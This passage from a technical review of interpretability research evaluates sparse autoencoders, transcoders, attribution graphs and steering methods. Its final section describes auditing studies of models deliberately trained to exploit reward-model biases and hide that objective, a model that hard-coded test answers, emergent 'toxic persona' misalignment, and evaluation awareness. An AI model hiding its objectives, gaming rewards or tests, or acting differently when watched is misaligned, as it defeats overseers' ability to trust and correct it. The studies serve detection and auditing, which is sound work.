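These results support the feature labels more than the proposed chain from city to state to capital. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital feature groups, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the best result. Some successes may therefore come from directly amplifying features for the new capital, which would be little evidence for the state step. Changing all three groups together worked best for only 15% of pairs.

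On three of the four kinds of question, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely led to the intended new answer. An experiment that measured only the drop in the original answer would have favoured the random features.

The Dallas result doesn't depend on transcoders, either, since Arora and colleagues found matching steps with ordinary neurons.

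### Does the replacement model work like the original?

Interventions on chosen cases can't show how accurate the graphs are overall. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. Some of this agreement follows from the test's design, because the interventions fixed the MLP outputs over three layers.

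A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compares the effects on later layers. One layer later, the activations of the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with each layer. Long chains in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones, unless an intervention has confirmed their effect on the output.

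CLTs can also make chains look shorter than they are. If one MLP layer turns A into B and a later one turns B into C, a CLT could represent this with a "B" feature and a "C" feature, or with a single early feature that writes both outputs. The single feature reproduces the outputs equally well, but the graph has no step from B to C.

The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature adds λ tanh(c‖D‖a) to the loss, where ‖D‖ is the combined length of its decoder directions, a is its value, and λ and c are constants. If c‖D‖a is 1 for each of two features, their total penalty is 2λ tanh(1) ≈ 1.52λ. A single feature that writes both outputs has c‖D‖a = √2, so its penalty is only λ tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89λ.

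Ameisen and colleagues found a likely example of a circuit graph misrepresenting the model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features activated one another in turn across many layers. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was easier to read but showed none of these interactions. If they also happen in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about how the answer arises.

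In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer each, respond to small changes in their input as the original MLPs do. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they compared the Jacobians, matrices that describe how each output changes with each input. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

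Almost all of that similarity came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder closely match a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone reached a similarity of about 0.3, compared with only about 0.05 for all the other features together. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested.

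These neuron features can have large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of the ones that matched neurons known to be important for addition cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The low similarity for other features is a reason to doubt graphs that rely on them, but it was measured only for very small changes to the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski also have preliminary evidence, from only two small CLTs, against the connections that CLTs make across layers.

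The standard scores for graphs don't show whether circuits survive direct tests. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error term. If each of three successive steps gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

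Newer designs improve these scores a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a CLT divide its active features freely among the layers instead of giving each layer the same number. Across 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. Higher scores mean that more of the graph is explained, but both are calculated from the graph alone, so neither shows whether the original model uses the same steps.

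### Adding attention to the graph

Attention depends on how well a query from one token matches a key from another. The model computes both from its activations, so researchers can divide the match into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use these contributions to explain attention patterns and add the results to attribution graphs. This analysis could help explain why the model attended to option B in the World War II question.

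*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that it uses far fewer attention connections. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the original to account for 90% of the measured influence. On one prompt, the number of relevant heads fell from more than forty to five. The resulting graphs are much simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

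### CircuitSteer

If a behaviour depends on features at several layers, steering at all of those layers might work better than steering at one. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CircuitSteer* with public SAEs. They connected two features at successive SAE layers if both were active on the same prompts and their decoder directions were similar. They kept the connections that were more common on prompts showing the target behaviour. They then averaged the decoder directions of the connected features at each layer and steered with all the averages at once.

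The study compared CircuitSteer with eight other methods, including prompting. A result counted only if the behaviour fell by at least 0.02 and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, stayed below 1.5 times its normal value.

| Behaviour to reduce | Gemma 2 2B: CircuitSteer | Gemma 2 2B: best other method | Llama 3.1 8B: CircuitSteer | Llama 3.1 8B: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
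| Toxic continuations of web text | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Toxic comments | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Anger | 0.135 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| Sycophancy | 0.057 | None qualified | 0.156 | 0.356 |

CircuitSteer's advantage is reliability more than effect size. It was the only method with a valid result in all eight cases; the next most consistent method had six. It had the largest effect in only three cases, and in one of those it led by just 0.003.

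The result is weak evidence for a circuit of the kind shown in the Dallas graph. Two features can be active together and point in similar directions without one causing the other, and Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their connections only approximate causal influence. Requiring similar directions also favours features that carry the same concept from layer to layer over steps that turn one concept into another, such as Dallas into Texas. The requirement does help with steering, since dropping it in their experiments made the text much less fluent for the hardest behaviours.

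Kaneko and colleagues train each layer's features to predict the next layer's. Features trained this way correspond more closely across layers, but the training partly rewards this correspondence. Kaneko and colleagues therefore treat interventions and ablations as the main independent evidence.

### What a failed intervention means

A swap can fail even if the graph is right. If researchers replace "Texas" with "California" and the model still answers "Austin", the features they changed may not have included all the Texas features, the error terms may still carry the information, or the direct route from Dallas may be enough to produce the answer. The intervention may also have been too weak. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment, the best strengths clustered around two values, and strengths outside those clusters could fail.

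A swap may also fail because the model can't reliably answer the target question even without steering. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked, probably because Gemma already gave their capitals a low probability. Researchers should therefore check the model's unsteered answers first.

If researchers inhibit "Dallas" and the answer doesn't change as predicted, measuring the features in between can help locate the problem. The table shows how to interpret the results.

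| Result of inhibiting "Dallas" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Texas" stays active | Other features or error terms also activate it, or the connection is wrong |
| "Texas" weakens but "say Austin" does not | Another route activates "say Austin", or the second connection is wrong |
| "say Austin" weakens but the model still answers "Austin" | The answer depends mainly on features outside the group |
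| The model writes nonsense | The intervention was too strong to test the graph |

If the predicted effects still don't appear when researchers intervene on more complete groups of features, try several strengths and let attention change, the model probably doesn't use the chain shown in the graph. The individual features could still matter through other connections. But if ablating them has no effect on any of the prompts where they are active, that is also evidence that the features themselves don't matter.

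## Would a random or retrained dictionary pass the same tests?

Dictionaries with partly random weights score almost as well as trained ones on several standard benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence that training found meaningful features. But no single partly random version did almost as well on every test, and the one that came closest had still learned a good deal during training. Retraining can also produce different features. In one study, SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features, and it isn't obvious that they can all describe the model correctly.

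### What a null comparison can show

A null comparison runs a test on something that lacks the property the test is meant to detect. Steering experiments use random directions of matched size for this. For a whole dictionary, researchers can hold some of its weights at random values or fit it to an untrained language model.

Suppose 90% of dictionaries with real features pass a benchmark, and so do 85% of dictionaries with random directions. If a new dictionary has a 50% chance of containing real features before the test, passing raises that chance only to 51%, because 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) = 0.51. If only 10% of the random dictionaries passed, it would rise to 90%. When a trained dictionary and random ones do equally well, the trained one may still have learned real features, but this benchmark can't show whether it did.

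### Known features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. Every SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data in size and sparsity. They then compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction.

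In the simplest version, where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. TopK, which sets the limit for each token separately, recovered 99.9% of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features, but the other three designs did not recover them.

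In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well partly because, in this setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity.

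Features in real models also tend to occur together, which this test leaves out. SynthSAEBench's artificial data include such correlations. TopK again came closest to the true directions there, with an average cosine of 0.64 at 20 active features, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it scored close to the trained one.

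### Dictionaries with frozen random weights

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value. Training changes only when each feature is active.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training can't choose what a feature responds to. It can only adjust the feature's threshold and decoder direction.
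- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

The headline result is that these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL. But each baseline score comes from the best baseline for that test. The table shows the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

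| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did best of the baselines at probing but poorly at editing. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the decoder's 0.55 is a gain of only about 0.05, roughly a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. The frozen decoder's directions also carried some information about real activations, because they were drawn to match the activations' overall spread. Directions drawn without this information scored 0.67 on one-feature probing.

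The frozen encoder's editing score is more troubling for SAEs, because the frozen encoder achieves nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's gain even though its encoder directions are random. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7, so RAVEL's supervised mask can apparently build a useful edit from features that make little sense individually.

Some of the small gaps also matter more than they seem to. With five features, the trained SAE's probes misclassified 15% of examples, compared with 20% for the best baseline's. At layer 19, the error rates were 10% and 17%. For editing, the ties at layer 19 and in Llama 3 8B provide very little evidence, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 there.

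Across 30 comparisons with frozen versions, the trained SAE was significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three random seeds, too few to treat the rest as ties, so it is too strong to say that the frozen versions "match" the trained SAE overall. The narrower conclusion still holds that a good score on these benchmarks isn't enough to show that an SAE learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

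### Why the soft-frozen version is only partly random

A cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. If r is a feature's random starting direction, training can turn it into

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a learned direction of length 1, perpendicular to r. The cosine between d and u is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the feature can point towards something meaningful about 30 times as strongly as chance would allow.

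The sum of several features can align even more closely with u. If nine features share the same u, their learned parts add up to 5.4u, while their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about 2.4, so the sum has a cosine of 0.91 with u. RAVEL copies many features at once, which may be why the soft-frozen version edits as well as a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of matching a given true direction exactly, but an edit doesn't need an exact match.

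They also tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which they take as more evidence that the score is insensitive to what the SAE has learned. But the score does seem to depend on learning, because the fully frozen decoder, with the same kind of random start, scored 0.56. Even a small learned part closed about three-quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE.

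Ordinary SAEs may also depend on their random initialization. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved. This observation motivated the soft-frozen test but covers only early training.

Chanin's benchmark audit, though not a direct reply to this work, found that on the five-dataset probing test used for the frozen baselines, two single scores from one-feature probes must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is likely to be real. On the 113-dataset version, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Running the baselines on the larger version could show whether the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is noise.

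Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, built from the known features of artificial data. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, so a benchmark can underrate a good dictionary as well as pass a bad one.

### SAEs trained on random models

The frozen baselines restrict what the SAE can learn. Heap and colleagues instead randomized the language model, and found similar label scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model.

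A short calculation shows how random weights can preserve features. Suppose a layer's input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Σ zᵢ vᵢ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ zᵢ (W vᵢ)

Text is a sparse input because any particular word is rare. A random linear layer changes the directions of the input's features but not which features are active or how strongly. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks could make their inputs look even sparser.

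Results from chess fit this explanation. Earlier researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or tied to a single input symbol, so a random network is less likely to carry it over directly from the input.

The comparison with a random model mainly undermines scores that depend only on activations, such as label scores. Researchers can't run the same comparison for steering or circuits, because a random model has no useful behaviour to change. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they recommend adding measures of how abstract the features are.

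### Two training runs, two dictionaries

An SAE's features also depend on its seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different seeds. According to Chanin's summary, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

That figure depends on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and more agreement after longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU design. In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs.

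Features that don't reappear after retraining seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different random seeds, across several models, layers and SAE designs. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

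As a group, however, the unstable features occupied roughly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that part differently. The study reproduced this with artificial data in which several true features shared a few dimensions. SAEs recovered the space the features shared but not the individual features.

### The same kind of feature in different SAE families

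When Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features, the token's logit fell significantly in 178 of 208 cases. They had selected features whose decoder directions resembled the token's input vector, and this resemblance alone could have produced the effect. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine settings when the control features resembled that vector about as closely.

The table gives the results by model and SAE family. The last column shows how often the token's rank at the ablated layer stayed within twice its original value. A rank that stayed in this range suggests that other features still carried the information.

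| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

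Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models, and the other dictionary families only on Gemma and GPT-2. Their experiments therefore can't support their conclusion that LlamaScope's features are unusually redundant even on the same base model.

The dictionary family made a difference on Gemma 3 1B, which gives a fairer comparison. The effect was significant in about a third of the layers with GemmaScope and in nearly three-quarters with BatchTopK. On Gemma 2 2B, the two families gave almost the same result.

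The cause of the difference is unclear. Across 627 pairs of features matched by token, ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than ablating its GemmaScope counterpart. But a smaller experiment that changed only the activation function favoured JumpReLU, which GemmaScope uses, over TopK. Layer depth also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter.

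Researchers who switch to another SAE should repeat the ablations, even if the new SAE has a feature with the same label. One dictionary may put most of the information about a token into a single feature while another spreads it over several, so ablating one feature in each would remove different amounts of that information.

### Correct directions that never switch on

An SAE feature can point in nearly the same direction as a true feature without having its causal role. Bal tested this in a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, counted it as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, and ablated it. A well-trained SAE matched all 22 features, but ablating two of the matches had no effect because they were never active when the true feature was present. A worse SAE matched 18,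 and ablating three of those had no effect.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, saying that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 threshold were inert. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were inert, but only one of those 17 had passed the threshold. The 14% that Bal reports for a production SAE also comes from a small count, one feature out of seven, matched at a looser cosine threshold of 0.5.

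All five inert matches in the later run occurred because the toy model had stored some features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE used a single feature for each pair. Because SAE feature activations can't be negative, this feature was active for one member of the pair and never for the other. Ablating it did nothing for the second member, but steering along the reversed direction worked very well.

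Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so a feature pointing in exactly the opposite direction counted as a perfect match. Counting only positive cosines would have excluded all five cases. One other feature, with a cosine of 0.92, was inert on Windows but didn't count as a match on Linux because of tiny rounding differences. The audit is therefore mostly a warning about how researchers match features. When they compare two training runs, they should also check that the matched features are active on the same text.

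### Can two different dictionaries both be right?

Two dictionaries can divide an activation differently and both give correct causal descriptions. Suppose the activation is (1, 3) and the model's score for a word is the first number, 1. The first dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with feature values 1 and 3. The second has the same directions turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with feature values 2.83 and 1.41. Both rebuild the activation exactly.

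| Ablation | Effect on the score, first dictionary | Effect on the score, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | Falls by 1 | Falls by 2 |
| Second feature | No change | Rises by 1 |
| Both features | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 |

Every entry in the table is true of the same model. The dictionaries give different results for single features because their features differ, but the same result for the two features together. One would expect this from unstable features that share a reproducible space.

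The first dictionary is more helpful because it clearly shows that only one direction matters, while the second describes two effects that partly cancel. If every later layer read only the first number, the first dictionary could reasonably be said to match the model's own units. But if one later component read the first number and another read the sum of the two, neither dictionary would be the best fit for both components.

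Researchers can accurately report the effect of ablating a feature without showing that the feature is a unit the model itself uses. The case that it is one is stronger if the feature reappears with a similar effect when the dictionary is retrained. If it doesn't, researchers can use the same rule to select features for the same behaviour from each dictionary, ablate each group, and compare the changes in the logits on new prompts. If the changes agree, the finding about the behaviour holds across dictionaries even though the individual features do not.

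Random directions can have effects too, so a causally valid feature also needs a label that predicts its effect. Korznikov and colleagues didn't steer with single features from their frozen dictionaries, a test that might distinguish frozen dictionaries from trained ones more clearly than probing did. A feature with a frozen decoder can still get a good label, because training determines which texts activate it. But its decoder direction is random, so steering with it should rarely make the model write about the labelled concept.

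## Have learned features shown researchers something they did not already know?

Researchers have gotten some useful leads from learned features. In 2025, auditors used them to help uncover a hidden training objective, and OpenAI researchers used them to find an explanation of why training on narrow bad advice can make a model broadly malicious. But in both cases other people reached much the same result without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn features, so it is hard to point to a discovery that only learned features made possible.

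### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers have to choose a concept and collect examples of it before they can build a probe or a difference-in-means direction. They can train an SAE without choosing a concept, so its features can include one that nobody thought to look for.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. SAEs lost to simpler methods in *AxBench* and the probing studies, where the researchers supplied the concept, but succeeded in studies that used them to find one. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say in advance that it will answer the question, even if it is as ordinary as surprise in a headline.

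One example uses news headlines and the number of clicks each received. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on embeddings, vectors that summarize whole texts. They pick the features that best predict clicks and have a language model label them, and the labels serve as hypotheses about which headlines get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

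Researchers can get a hypothesis from a feature that has no causal role in any model, because they can then label the headlines directly and ignore the activations. In the other main example, which does concern causation, Lindsey and colleagues found that a "rabbit" feature was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model began the second line of a couplet, which it ended with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme.

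Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts, such as steering a model away from sycophancy. Another objection is that simpler methods can also lead to discoveries. For example, a linear probe also revealed the punctuation flaw. Even so, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes discoveries like this one as the best current case for SAEs.

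Researchers also debated the point on LessWrong after Google DeepMind published its negative results. Neel Nanda, who worked on that study, agreed that most of the interesting applications of SAEs are in discovery, but thought good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs worked very well. Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering, which is useful for a first look at data, and doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs.

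Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on SHIFT, attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He expects more value from removing signals that researchers already know about but have no data to isolate, as SHIFT does. He accepts, however, that in SHIFT's test on biographies, simply deleting the gendered words from the text also works well.

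### The hidden-objective audit

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it to hide its objective of pleasing reward models.

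Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The table combines accounts from *AI Safety at the Frontier* (a review of safety research) and VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Model weights, training data and SAEs | Yes, with features related to reward-model bias |
| One | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | Yes, by writing the start of the model's reply |
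| One | Ordinary API access only | No |

The team without SAEs made the model begin its reply with a private note about what it should avoid mentioning, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The API-only team's failure is weak evidence for SAEs, because that team also lacked the weights and the training data.

Researchers who knew the answer later compared eight techniques and found that SAE features and analysis of the training data were the most effective. Keyword searches of the data worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. But Marks, a lead author of the audit, later described semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact words, as a good baseline. The biases were easy to find this way because some of the training documents described them outright.

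According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the SAE's training data included the same documents, which probably made it easier for the SAE to learn features about reward-model bias. They rebuilt the misaligned model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on those documents.

One of the 20 features most active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding unnecessary decimal points or recommending films. The feature could have been valuable to an auditor, because two sampling tricks that had sometimes exposed the original model almost never worked on this one. But in the unmodified Llama, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether an auditor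 would have recognized its importance. They also didn't intervene on the feature, so its causal role is unknown.

### An audit of 56 models

A contest between four teams is too small to compare tools reliably. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. The agent always had ordinary chat access, and the researchers added one tool at a time. They ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and counted a run as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

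The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat access alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

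Some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have learned more from the same features. These results measure whether features help someone find a behaviour, which a feature could do even if it had no effect on that behaviour.

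### The "toxic persona" feature

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment comes closer to joining discovery with a causal test. Jan Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. They looked for the cause as follows:

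1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training.
2. Run GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and rank the features by how much their average value rose.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
4. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and keep the highest that leaves incoherence at 10% or less.
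5. Select the ten features that control misalignment most strongly.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character. When told to make a wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature suppressed their malicious answers. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

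Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that persona, which then affects other answers. They tested part of this by steering the original model with the toxic persona feature and measuring its loss on the training examples. The loss fell on every set of bad advice but rose on almost every set of good advice, as the explanation predicts.

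The feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

### How strong is the persona evidence?

The results are unlikely to come from a general disturbance, because the researchers steered in both directions and limited incoherence. They also steered all 1,000 candidate features at the same strength, and most did not make the final ten, so the candidates provide a comparison. But the selection procedure didn't include random directions. The researchers also used the same 44 questions to choose the features and measure their main effects, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they are.

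In work published at about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a direction with similar effects using a method that needs less compute. They computed a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models better behaved. The direction had no label, so it didn't explain the behaviour by itself.

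However, the persona also showed up in plain text. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. They say SAEs got them to an answer faster than simpler methods, but they didn't measure the difference. The SAE probably helped most by providing both a direction to test and a readable explanation.

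The researchers also knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had questions that reliably produced it. To see what they could have found without those questions, they ranked the features again using only examples from the bad training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor could have read 100 labels, though the right ones are easier to notice when you already know the answer.

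### Cases from 2026

The persona result also holds in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features before and after misaligned training in four open models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for safety and the assistant's identity became less so. Steering with individual features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered that of misaligned models almost to its original level.

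Researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A difference-in-means direction could probably have reproduced the steering, but it would not have separated sarcasm from deception.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds the random control that OpenAI's selection procedure lacked. It identifies a group of persona directions before any misaligned training and compares them with random groups of the same size. The result supports the explanation that the persona exists before the misaligned training, which then strengthens it. It is evidence for this explanation more than for any particular SAE feature.

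AI companies now use features when they test models before release. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that during later training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become more aware of being tested and its features related to evaluations had become more active. They then steered with those features, as *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes. The features gave them a way to test the effects of this awareness, but the concept was not new to them.

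Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features and attribution graphs among the practical tools in its alignment assessment. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally in Claude Mythos Preview, including ones labeled "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Gradient estimates are weaker evidence than an intervention, but they are better than some other ways of choosing features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tested four models and found that gradient estimates came closer to the measured effects of steering than the scores researchers often use to find features. But the steering was very weak, typically changing the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, so the estimates may not hold for stronger interventions.

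Anthropic's most detailed discoveries of 2026 came from an alternative to SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, this method needs no concept chosen in advance, but it produces sentences instead of numbered features. The descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them in other ways.

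They used it to investigate three behaviours:

- **Replies in the wrong language.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept returning to the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. A search for training examples that mix languages might have found them with less work.
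- **An ignored calculation.** Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with an "ends in 91" feature outweighing an "ends in 92" feature. Here the SAE features confirmed a hypothesis instead of suggesting it, and the graph estimated their effects from gradients.
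- **A response to a hidden reward.** A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the difference into a steering direction and applied it at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction, and it never gave an answer that wasn't a number.

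The reward experiment has the clearest control of the three, but it did not use SAE features, and changing the system prompt would have been an easier way to show that the reward mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the new method to AI agents investigating the model from the 2025 audit. These agents found the cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without access to the training data.
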